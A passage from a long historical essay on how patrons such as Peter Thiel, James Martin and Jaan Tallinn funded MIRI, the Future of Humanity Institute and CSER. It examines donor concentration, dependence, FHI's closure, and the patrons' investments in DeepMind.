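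Some of these donors also did research, which made them more like active members of a small movement than ordinary charitable donors. Henrik Jonsson, who gave about $54,500, wrote a paper on machine ethics with Carl Shulman in 2009. Rolf Nelson gave $21,810 and co-wrote another paper that year. Nate Soares gave $33,230, nearly all of it before 2015, when he became MIRI's executive director.

After reading the institute's tax returns, Reinhart wrote that it relied heavily on major donors. He had expected it to depend on small gifts from futurism enthusiasts, but these were a minor source of money. In 2011 Louie Helm, who helped with fundraising, lamented that the institute's page on the Facebook charity service Causes was stuck at $9,606. That was about 1 per cent of what the institute had raised from all donors in 2010. People could also give directly, so the page does not measure all small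 donations, but it does show that a million visitors to a website did not mean a large number of donors.

MIRI's 2021 list of 38 past donors gives some idea of how giving was distributed among early supporters. The Thiel Foundation had given almost exactly twice as much as the other 37 combined, who gave about $827,000. This comparison exaggerates Thiel's importance, because the most loyal supporters, including Tallinn and Evans, kept giving after 2014 and so appear on a separate list. Still, among the other 37, only Cartmell had given more than $100,000, and only four had given between $50,000 and $100,000.

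The donor base broadened between 2010 and 2014. Donations from everyone except Thiel came to about $506,000 in 2010 and at least $1,079,000 in 2013, assuming the match was his only gift that year. His share fell because others gave more, while his own known gift stayed at $250,000. The institute also gained new donors who gave useful amounts, such as the ten people who took up his three-for-one offer.

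But much of the new money came from other well-off individuals. If the summer 2014 drive reached its target, Tallinn, Evans and Schwall provided 16 per cent of that year's donations through the match alone. One reader commented under the appeal that they had sent a cheque for $15,000, a large individual gift for a small charity. MIRI said in the same appeal that it was looking into federal research funding, including from the US National Science Foundation, but in 2014 it still depended on people who could afford to give thousands of dollars.

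### FHI's 60 per cent

Sandberg puts FHI's sources of funding between 2005 and 2016 at 60 per cent from the Oxford school, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers were creating a shared danger by relying on the same models of catastrophes. The sums that Sandberg gives allow a check:

| Source | Amount | Share of these sums | Sandberg's figure |
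|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford school, two grants | £2.5 million | 60% | 60% |
| Amlin, 2013 to 2016 | £0.9 million | 22% | 20% |
| Private donors | £0.76 million | 18% | 20% |

The split is therefore correct, with some rounding, for the money it covers. The private donors' £760,000 may or may not include the £225,000 that one person added to the school's second grant. If it does not, the school's share falls to 57 per cent, which still rounds to 60.

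The split seems to leave out public research grants. It does not list the EU, which funded ENHANCE, or the European Research Council, which awarded FHI €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution, apparently in 2015. It also omits the $1.8 million that Sandberg reports FHI researchers received that year in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. These last two awards were worth about £2.6 million at 2015 exchange rates. Adding them to the £4.16 million in the table would reduce the school's share to 37 per cent.

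That is too low for the period of the early patrons, because FHI would have spent most of the two awards after 2015. If Amlin had paid half of its £900,000 by the end of 2014, and private donors had given their full £760,000, the school's £2.5 million was 67 per cent of the total. FHI's part of ENHANCE would have had to bring in more than £450,000 to lower the share to 60 per cent. That amount is not public, but 60 per cent is a reasonable estimate for the years to 2014, even though the split that produced it is incomplete.

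Other descriptions make FHI look much less dependent on a patron. *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a forum post from November 2012, says that FHI had traditionally sought standard academic funding. FHI was then paying Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg from unassigned money until it could find grants for them. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) puts FHI's income at about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants. This does not contradict Sandberg, because by 2017 the school's money had run out and the European grant had begun. The 2012 description differs from his partly because FHI's staff received the school's money as a university grant, although it came largely or entirely from Martin's fortune.

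One year's accounts, from about 2009, show how few givers there were. FHI reported that roughly half of its budget came from the school and half from philanthropists, and it listed the donations without most of the names:

- **Philanthropist 1:** £161,308
- **Bright Horizons Foundation:** £46,072
- **Philanthropist 3:** £13,435
- **Philanthropist 2:** £9,392
- **Other donations:** £780

These donations add up to about £231,000. The school provided the other half of the budget, which implies a total of about £462,000. The largest individual donor gave 35 per cent of the total, so that donor and the school together covered 85 per cent. The unlisted small donors gave less than £800 combined.

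Private giving to FHI was also very uneven from year to year. The £231,000 from this one year equals 30 per cent of the private donations Sandberg reports for the whole period before 2016. The average was about £70,000 a year, but FHI had one very generous supporter around 2009 and received much less private money in most other years.

### The three budgets side by side

CSER has not published a budget for its first years. Tallinn's seed money, reportedly about £125,000, had to last roughly 15 months before other donors contributed, so CSER was probably spending around £100,000 a year.

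FHI's income for 2013 can also only be estimated. The school's second grant was worth £400,000 a year, and the private supplement to it £75,000 a year. Amlin's £900,000 adds £225,000 to £300,000 a year, depending on whether it covered four years or three. The total is £700,000 to £775,000 before any other donations. These sums can reasonably be counted together because FHI and the programme that received the school's grant had the same director and premises, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014). Ó hÉigeartaigh managed both, as well as the work with Amlin.

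| Institution | Income around 2009 | Income in 2013 | Largest known giver in 2013 | Giver's share of 2013 income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | $632,000 | $1.72 million | Thiel | 15% |
| FHI | £462,000 (about $710,000) | £700,000 to £775,000 (about $1.1 million to $1.2 million) | Oxford school | 52% to 57% |
| CSER | did not exist | about £100,000 (about $160,000) | Tallinn | nearly all |

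MIRI's 2013 income was unusually high because it included $365,806 from the sale of assets. MIRI spent only $702,093 that year and saved the rest. MIRI and FHI were therefore closer in what they could spend on research than in income, and CSER could spend far less than either.

MIRI and FHI probably differed in concentration because they raised money in different ways. MIRI ran public fundraising drives every year and had a large online readership. FHI had a university's name and a large grant from one school, but few members of the public gave to it. CSER had only just started, so having a single donor was normal.

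The three institutions had a combined income of about $3 million in 2013. Thiel's $250,000, the Oxford school's £400,000 and Tallinn's seed money come to just over $1 million, or about a third of that. Excluding MIRI's sale of assets, which was not a gift, their share is nearly two-fifths. Tallinn may also have given to MIRI that year, which would raise the share a little.

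## Dependence: what followed when a patron left, died or stayed

An institution depends on a donor to the extent that it would suffer if he stopped giving. Dependence differs from concentration, which is the share of income he provides. A charity that gets half its budget from one donor depends on him very little if three others are ready to replace him. It may depend more on a donor who gives a tenth, if that money pays the rent and nobody else is willing to.

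Savings matter as well. If a patron gives *g* a year, other people replace *r* of it when he stops, and the institution has *S* in the bank, it can go on as before for

*S* ÷ (*g* − *r*) years.

The Singularity Institute had roughly $32,000 at the end of 2004, enough to cover the loss of $100,000 a year for less than four months. In 2013, by then called MIRI, it took in about $1.02 million more than it spent. That surplus alone would have covered the loss of Thiel's $250,000 for four years.

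### Thiel leaves

Thiel's last gift with a known date is the matching gift that other donors met in full in December 2013. MIRI's donor lists show that practically all of his money arrived before 2015, so he must have stopped between that winter and the end of 2014. Neither he nor MIRI seems to have announced it.

Thiel gave his own explanation in a talk in January 2023. He recalled the Singularity Institute as a group that had wanted technology to advance faster, with a little care along the way. When he reconnected with people from that circle around 2015, they seemed less keen to push AI forward. He compared them to an escapist camp at the Burning Man festival and said they had drifted from transhumanism towards something like Luddism.

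The date fits the end of Thiel's gifts, but his explanation is a little too simple. The institute had been turning from building AI to studying its dangers since about 2006, and Thiel made his most elaborate offer in 2013, when that change was largely complete. Yudkowsky became much gloomier in public in 2022, and Thiel may have projected some of that gloom back onto 2015. Thiel was still interested in AI non-profits. In December 2015 OpenAI, then a new non-profit that planned to build advanced AI itself, named him among its backers. His backing supports his claim that he wanted faster progress, but it also suggests that he may have left MIRI simply because he had found something he liked better.

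His later remarks were much more hostile. In a podcast from August 2024, partially transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he discussed extinction and apocalyptic stories alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had become a major funder of AI safety. In the autumn of 2025 he lectured in San Francisco on the Antichrist, whom he imagined as someone who would win power by promising to stop dangerous technology. He gave Yudkowsky as an example. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* treats this as funny because Thiel was partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career.

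Thiel gave more closed-door talks in Nashville in October 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he accused both men of seizing on AI's unpopularity and presented regulation as a step towards a "one world government". By then he feared what governments would do in the name of safety more than he feared AI itself. The talks came a decade after he stopped donating and don't explain why he stopped, but they make it very unlikely that he will start again.

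MIRI suffered little visible harm from losing Thiel as a donor. It raised $1.24 million in 2014, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had far more money than Thiel, gave it $500,000, twice the size of his last match. Open Philanthropy had organised a detailed review of five of MIRI's best recent papers and made the grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. There is no sign that Thiel, who liked the idea, ever asked for such a review.

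The replacement was incomplete at first. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, a forum post from the end of 2016, reports that MIRI had missed its latest fundraising target by $160,000. Donors made up the difference in November and December, but MIRI said lack of money still limited its hiring. Over the following decade the problem largely went away. By April 2026 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $15.9 million, almost ten times as much as Thiel, and Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ether, had given $5.4 million.

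### Martin dies

James Martin died in June 2013. Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013) calls the school his "permanent legacy", which was true financially because he had already handed over the capital. His death ended the chance of further gifts but did not reduce the yearly return on that capital. If he had instead personally paid the school £3 million a year, Oxford would have had to start negotiating with his heirs that summer to continue the funding.

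FHI owned none of this capital. The school's second grant continued for about eighteen months after Martin's death and ended roughly on schedule, at the end of 2014 or in 2015. His death did not cause the grant to end, but FHI lost the person who had argued for it on his visits to Oxford, shortly before the school had to decide whether to fund a third term. He might have persuaded the school to do so, but it preferred to start research and let others take over, and by 2015 others were willing to support FHI.

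### New money for FHI, 2015 to 2018

With the private supplement, the school's second grant had been worth about £475,000 a year. FHI replaced it within months. It did so with the two awards of 2015: $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, most of it Elon Musk's money, and €2 million from the European Research Council. At the exchange rates of the time, these sums came to about £1.2 million and £1.4 million. If FHI spread Musk's money over three years and the European grant over five, they brought in

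£1.2 million ÷ 3 + £1.4 million ÷ 5 ≈ £680,000 a year.

FHI lost its largest funder but ended up with more money. Much of this was good timing, since the school kept funding it until Bostrom finished *Superintelligence*, which Musk praised shortly before making his gift.

According to Sandberg, a noticeable number of ordinary people also began sending small sums to the university for FHI. But the large donations came from Open Philanthropy, which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. The Oxford Martin School reported that the foundation had committed £6 million of the 2018 sum up front and earmarked the rest, up to £7.3 million, for recruiting staff. More than half of the promised maximum therefore depended on whether FHI could hire.

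FHI grew for a while, reaching about 40 people, roughly ten times its original size. It set up a team on biological risks and a two-year programme for young researchers, and staff squeezed desks into their old office building wherever they could.

### Closing with money unspent

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. Negotiation sometimes eased the freeze, but fixed-term contracts kept running out and people left. By June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 grant was never spent, but he gives no figure.

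His explanation is "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One of FHI's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 e-mails, the effort needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who ran an FHI project forecasting the spread of Covid-19, told Ough that a donor had offered to pay to expand it to the whole world. Kulveit said it proved too difficult for the university to take the money, partly because he wanted to hire outside software engineers.

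Oxford has said very little about the closure beyond a public statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

Many people suspected another reason for the closure, a racist e-mail that Bostrom had written in 1996. He published it with an apology in January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom asked whether the affair had anything to do with the closure, and says he was told it did not. The freeze was already more than two years old when the e-mail became public, so the e-mail cannot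 have started the trouble, though it probably made it worse.

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute before moving to CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, called his leadership autocratic and thought much of the research was poor. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

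These accounts are fairly consistent. The faculty was slow, FHI was careless about maintaining good relations with it, and both problems grew as the institute became larger than the faculty that housed it. Senior staff discussed joining a college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford, but they valued the university's name and did none of these. FHI's governance team did leave in 2021 and continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

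FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. The foundation could offer £13.3 million, but it could not employ anyone or sign a contract at Oxford. FHI was damaged by the withdrawal of its host rather than of a patron. Martin's money, by contrast, had come through a school within the university that wanted FHI to exist. When the school's funding ended, FHI may have lost an ally inside Oxford that mattered more than £400,000 a year.

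### Tallinn stays

Tallinn kept giving, in much larger amounts than before. In 2020 he promised to give each year, for five years, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest Ether price. In 2024 that price was $2,100, so he owed at least $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that he funded $51 million of grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. That is about 250 times what he reportedly spent on starting CSER.

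Most of this money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A copy of the fund's home page on Longterm Wiki gives its totals, which may include other donors' money in some of the earlier years:

| Year | Gifts and grants |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2 million |
| 2020 | $5 million |
| 2021 | $20 million |
| 2022 | $16 million |
| 2023 | $33 million |
| 2024 | $41 million |
| 2025 | $35 million |

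Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. He had planned to give between $10 million and $20 million that year, and the round's recommendations totaled $34.33 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For 2026 the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, again with Tallinn as funder, and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

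He no longer picks recipients in cafés. In 2025 twelve advisers stated how much good they thought each further dollar would do at each applicant, since the money that keeps a small group open is usually worth more than the money for its tenth employee. Tallinn stated in a similar way how much he trusted each adviser with each further dollar. Software then worked out how the advisers would divide various sums, and he made some final adjustments. The advisers included Ó hÉigeartaigh, as well as Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon from MIRI. (Nearly all of the money recommended for MIRI came from a separate panel.)

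CSER now seems to depend very little on Tallinn. It is not among the more than 80 entries on the fund's published list for 2025, though the list is not quite complete and the centre may receive money from him in other ways. Tallinn's seed money helped the centre get started, and by the time its research began it already had several other funders.

The list includes several names from the earlier history. MIRI was due to receive up to $1,607,000, which was $20,000 less than Thiel gave it in total. The Centre for the Governance of AI was due $756,000, a programme on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School $311,000, and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which Bostrom set up after leaving Oxford, $60,000.

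Most of MIRI's sum, $1,392,000, was a matching pledge. Across the whole round, matching pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28 per cent of the recommendations. The fund introduced them that year partly to make its recipients more independent, and it favoured applicants who agreed to take money in this form. Tallinn wanted them to raise money more widely because his fund had become "ridiculously contested". This also means that many applicants have no better source of money. CSER, Tallinn's first institution, has outgrown its need for him and would probably survive if he stopped giving tomorrow. But the field as a whole has come to need him more, and dozens of groups that did not exist in 2014 would have to find another funder quickly. Some of them would close.

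### When the period ended

The best date for the end of the early patrons' period is 2015. By then Martin had died, Thiel had stopped giving to MIRI, and the Oxford school's money for FHI was running out. That same year, FHI won its European grant and CSER hired its first researchers with money that came mostly from other sources.

The early period arguably ended slightly later. Musk's gift in January 2015 was as personal as Thiel's or Martin's giving, and it funded a good part of FHI's work over the next three years. MIRI did not receive large grants from a professional foundation until 2016, and FHI did not until 2017. On that view Musk was the last of the early patrons, although he gave through an institute that distributed the money by open competition, which none of the other three had done by then.

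Individuals continued to fund the research. Open Philanthropy distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also patrons in the strict sense. But they hired staff who review applications and publish their reasons, and the sums were so much larger that a gift of $250,000 no longer made anyone an institution's most important donor.

### One foundation or three patrons

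Whether this made the field safer depends on what one is worried about. Suppose that each of three patrons, acting independently, has a 10 per cent chance of stopping in any given year, and that a foundation with a professional staff has a 5 per cent chance. If three institutions have one patron each, the chance that at least one of them loses its main funder is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent,

but the chance that all three do so in the same year is only one in a thousand. If they share the foundation, both chances are 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real. Each institution is safer with the foundation, while the field becomes more likely to lose everything at once.

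In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, a young cryptocurrency billionaire, was preparing to give enormous sums to work on humanity's long-term future. That summer, many of the people in the building that FHI shared with other organisations seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas to see him. His companies collapsed that autumn amid a huge fraud. MIRI's list of past donors still includes $132,226 from Alameda Research, his trading firm. Organisations that had already planned their budgets around him were in serious trouble, while those with other funders lost money they had only hoped to receive.

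A large foundation is more likely to refuse a grant than to disappear, and a refusal matters more when there is nobody else to ask. The early patrons at least had different tastes. Thiel liked ambitious outsiders, Martin liked universities, and Tallinn cared most about AI. But people who hadn't met any of them had little chance of getting money, whereas Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) funded MIRI despite doubting its research. Open Philanthropy also never became the only option, since Tallinn and Buterin were giving millions of their own. On balance, MIRI and FHI were less dependent in 2018 than in 2008, at least financially.

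This is less clearly true of the field in 2026, because so many of its donors now own shares in the same few companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next large increase in funding depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is about 2,000 times what Tallinn gave in 2024.

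Tallinn's fortune has also become tied to AI. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and the company has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's Russian-language article *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). In December he called for a moratorium on developing the most advanced models, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). If governments imposed one, he would probably have much less to give away, and so would most of the people who might replace him. The early patrons' fortunes did not carry that shared risk because they came from different businesses.

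## Influence: whether the patrons chose the questions

A donor can supply most of an institute's income, and be hard to replace, without having any say in what it studies. Critics of existential-risk research often make a stronger claim, that a few rich men decided which dangers researchers would take seriously. Money can have that effect in at least four ways:

- Selection: the patron backs people who already hold a view he likes. Nobody has to change their mind, but those people get salaries and others do not.
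- Conditions: the patron attaches terms to the gift, such as a topic or a list of results.
- Anticipation: researchers guess what will please the patron and adjust their work, although he has not asked them to.
- Investment: the patron owns part of a business that could gain or lose from the research.

The claim that the patrons chose the questions combines three premises:

1. Each patron already had a definite view about which questions mattered.
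2. He used his money to favour those questions, in one or more of these four ways.
3. As a result, the field studied different questions from the ones it would otherwise have studied.

A patron can change which questions a field studies without changing any researcher's mind, simply by choosing whom to fund. Suppose twenty people want to study human extinction, and five care most about AI, five about disease, five about nuclear war and five about climate. If a patron hires only the five who care most about AI, all the paid work will be on AI.

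### Who persuaded whom

Tallinn got his view of AI from Yudkowsky's essays before he began funding Yudkowsky's institute, so he does not fit the premise that the patrons arrived with definite views. Thiel's case is less clear. The New Atlantis reports that on a panel at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur since he was young. He said that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", but he did not say who had told him about it.

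Thiel cannot have chosen the institute's subject, however. Yudkowsky had already listed Friendly AI among its topics in a 2001 announcement, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Thiel's first known gift came more than four years later.

Yudkowsky continued to persuade donors through his writing. In 2010 he began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first came across the institute through the story.

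Martin had definite views, but AI was only one of his 17 "megaproblems", and about 94 per cent of his school's initial income went to things other than FHI. Ough mentions that Martin also produced a documentary featuring Bostrom, so he knew what kind of thinker Bostrom was. But the approach came from Bostrom. If Martin had wanted an institute for AI risk in 2005, he could have paid for one outright.

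The patrons may still have shaped the field through what they chose to fund, even though the researchers did much of the persuading. Thiel and Tallinn had both made their money from software, and they probably found an argument about self-improving programs easier to follow, and more exciting, than one about crop failures. Of the roughly $3 million that the three institutions took in during 2013, more than half went to MIRI, which worked only on AI. Patrons who had made their money in pharmaceuticals might have produced a field concerned mostly with engineered diseases.

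Large American foundations such as MacArthur and Carnegie had paid for work on nuclear weapons for decades, and governments paid for research on climate and infectious disease, so work on AI did not necessarily take money from work on other dangers. The patrons' preferences had the most effect on a subject that hardly anyone else was funding.

### The mission on the tax returns

If the patrons had set conditions, the Singularity Institute is a good place to look for them, because every year it had to tell the American tax authorities what it was for. The wording changed several times between 2000 and 2013:

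| Period | Stated purpose | Donors around that time | Staff and ideas around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI | The founders, then Thiel from December 2005 | Yudkowsky plans to build the machine himself |
| From 2007 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AI | Thiel backs the $400,000 drive | Ben Goertzel, who wants to build general AI, becomes director of research |
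| 2010 to 2012 | Develop the theory of safe AI, build a research community and improve humanity's chances of survival | Thiel gives $250,000, and Tallinn backs his first match | Goertzel's work with the institute ends |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact | Thiel offers his three-for-one match | The institute has sold the Summit and concentrates on mathematics |

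The purpose stated on the institute's tax return lagged behind its thinking, at least in the early years. Yudkowsky realised at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality. In 2004 he published a proposal for giving such a machine goals based on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The stated purpose stayed the same until 2007. Small charities often copy such statements from one year's form to the next, so the date of a change is weak evidence of when anyone's views changed.

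The best case for donor influence is the institute's rewording of its statement in 2007. According to the *Timeline*, the institute adopted the new wording in May, the same month it announced the fundraising drive that Thiel was backing. It may well have rewritten the statement for the drive. But the new version mostly replaced "Friendly", Yudkowsky's own term, with words a stranger could understand. The institute still meant to develop a machine that could improve itself, so the drive probably affected how it described its work more than the work itself.

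The statement used from 2010 was the first to mention human survival. Tallinn, whose main concern was survival, was becoming a major donor at about that time. But Yudkowsky had already written about AI as a threat to humanity in 2005, in a chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's book, when Tallinn was still at Skype. Goertzel's departure is another plausible reason for the change. The institute had helped found OpenCog, his project to build general AI, in 2008, and without him it had less reason to describe itself as a builder of AI.

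By 2013 building a machine had moved to the end of the statement, which said the institute would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build a smarter-than-human system only "as necessary". MIRI's staff said the institute was also turning to mathematics because FHI and newer organisations were by then doing the strategic research and movement-building well, while few people other than Yudkowsky were working on the technical problem.

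Thiel's wishes don't easily explain the institute's overall direction. In 2001 its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", and over the next twelve years it became steadily more cautious. Thiel later complained that the group had lost its enthusiasm for progress, so if he tried to steer it, he failed. The changes would have suited Tallinn better, but he and the institute both got their caution from Yudkowsky.

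Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an outsider who had given the institute no money, may have influenced it more than either patron. In May 2012 he published a long critique that led the institute to reconsider its research priorities and how it explained itself to donors. His opinion mattered partly because GiveWell could direct other people's money, so the institute may have been responding to the prospect of funding. It may also have responded simply because the critique was good.

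### FHI's complaint about project money

FHI said that a shortage of private donors forced it into less relevant work. If it was right, unrestricted gifts from rich individuals steered researchers less than ordinary grants did.

For its largest early project, on human enhancement, FHI had promised the European Union results, which Sandberg calls "deliverables". The staff tried to produce these while keeping a "protected space" for the questions they cared about more. Enhancement was already one of FHI's own interests, but the EU grant probably made the staff write more about it than they otherwise would have.

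The insurance research that Amlin paid for is a better example. Around 2013 one of FHI's grants had ended and it had failed to win another, so it depended heavily on the insurance project to keep its key researchers and the staff who ran the institute. Amlin, a company rather than an individual patron, plainly chose the question when it brought FHI the problem of insurers' shared catastrophe models. In 2015 the partners produced a system for scoring the danger. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to another Oxford institute.

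FHI's managers defended the project by arguing that Amlin's money was not available to other groups working on existential risk, so FHI was not taking it from them. They also hoped that good work on a respectable topic would make the stranger topics more credible. Both reasons are sensible, but one would also expect managers who needed the contract to give them.

Private money could also come with conditions. In the online exchange around 2011 in which FHI made its complaint, a supporter suggested that donors could fund positions devoted to machine intelligence, at about $200,000 for two years. FHI later ran an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety, and the name suggests that Tamas, a technology investor, gave money specifically for that topic.

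FHI may also have anticipated the donors' wishes in this exchange. Many of the potential donors shared the Singularity Institute's views, and one asked how much of an unrestricted gift would go to research they cared about. FHI answered that a high fraction would, because its own preferences were probably much the same as theirs. This may have been a plain statement of fact, since FHI was turning towards AI at the time, but it was also what the donors wanted to hear.

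FHI's public descriptions of its mission do not suggest that it was following any one funder. Sandberg reprints the versions from its website. In 2005 FHI hoped to become "humanity's best effort" at understanding its long-term prospects. From 2007 to 2011 it wrote about "big picture questions", changing the wording slightly almost every year, and none of these statements of its aim mentioned AI or extinction. Such a broad mission ruled out few topics, which may be why FHI liked it. Looking back, Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum.

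### Why CSER did not confine itself to AI

The range of CSER's research suggests that patrons did not choose the questions. Tallinn was almost its only donor at first, and AI was the danger that worried him most, but the centre's remit also included biotechnology and climate change from the start. Its researchers later worked on nuclear war as well.

One reason is that Tallinn needed Rees, whose main worry was biotechnology. Tallinn could have paid for an AI institute without Rees, but it probably would not have been at Cambridge. He had to share decisions with people like Rees if he wanted the institute to have academic respectability.

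The breadth may also have suited him. If he already saw the other risks as "gateway drugs" to AI, he may have accepted the wide remit as a tactic. But the other subjects did not fade once the centre had established itself, as one would expect if the remit had been a tactic. *Climate Endgame*, a widely discussed 2022 paper led by the CSER researcher Luke Kemp, examined the worst outcomes of global warming. Meanwhile, much of Cambridge's work on AI went to a separate body, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity.

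### Stakes in DeepMind

Thiel and Tallinn also invested in companies trying to build the technology whose risks they paid others to study. The most important early example was DeepMind, and the Singularity Institute helped bring about Thiel's investment in it.

In 2010 DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were looking for money when few investors were interested in AI. According to *Book Review*, a blog post on Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis then went to a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). He had been one of the best young chess players in the world, knew that Thiel loved chess, and had spent a year preparing to use the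 game to get his attention. Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million.

That first investment was larger than all the donations that MIRI credits to Thiel's foundation. Thiel had helped start the Summit with a matching gift four years earlier, so his charity led indirectly to one of his best investments.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives most of the holdings from the company's annual return, and Tallinn has said that his fund ended up with about 1 per cent. At the reported price of $600 million, the stakes were worth roughly this much:

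| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel's firm) | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Tallinn's fund | not given | about 1% | $6 million |

(The three founders together held more than Thiel's firm, at 31 per cent, so the headline is true only of each founder separately. Metz and colleagues put Google's offer at $650 million, which would raise every value by about 8 per cent.)

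Only part of the $164 million was Thiel's, because a venture fund also invests other people's money. The firm may also have put more into DeepMind after 2010. Still, the $164 million was about a hundred times his total gifts to the Singularity Institute. Tallinn's stake was worth perhaps eighteen times his documented gifts to the institute and CSER up to 2014.

These investments cannot explain why the two men began to give, since both were donors before DeepMind existed, and Tallinn's fund invested only in the company's second and third rounds. Thiel's last known match was filled in December 2013, the month before Google bought DeepMind. The timing is probably a coincidence, because he backed OpenAI less than two years later, but he may have lost interest in the institute's subject when he no longer had a company in it.

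The patrons' stakes in AI companies could still have influenced the research after 2010. A shareholder would prefer researchers to reassure the public about these companies, but MIRI and FHI did the opposite. Critics answer that a warning about an all-powerful technology also advertises it. At least one case supports them. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis told Musk that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

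The arguments about risk also affected the terms of DeepMind's sale. Its founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any general AI. Google accepted these terms, which Facebook had refused. Ideas that the patrons' charities had helped to spread therefore led to limits on a company the patrons partly owned, although Google already controlled it by the time the board first met in August 2015.

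Thiel seems to have treated DeepMind as an ordinary contrarian investment. *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's history, reports that Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. If he had been using his charity to promote his shares, he would presumably have welcomed the growing popularity of AI.

Tallinn has since made it a policy to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on making AI safer. He reasons that well-known founders can easily raise money without him, and that if AI advances quickly, his shares will make him richer just when safety research most needs his money. He accepts that it is fair to criticise him for funding a technology he fears. The policy also has practical drawbacks, since shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and an investor may find it awkward to condemn a company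 he partly owns.

Gifts and investments sometimes overlapped. In 2018 and 2020 Tallinn gave the London company Faculty cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for research on AI safety, according to Kahn. His investment firm owned just under 9 per cent of Faculty. The research dealt with bias, privacy and how to explain a system's decisions, and the company could also use it in its commercial work. Tallinn said the same methods might make a much more capable system safer, which is plausible, but the gift also helped a business he partly owned.

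### MetaMed

Tallinn and Thiel also both backed MetaMed, a medical firm that sold wealthy clients personal reviews of the research on their illnesses. Michael Vassar left the presidency of the Singularity Institute to set it up in 2012. Thiel put in $500,000, twice his largest known matching offer to the institute. The firm closed within a few years.

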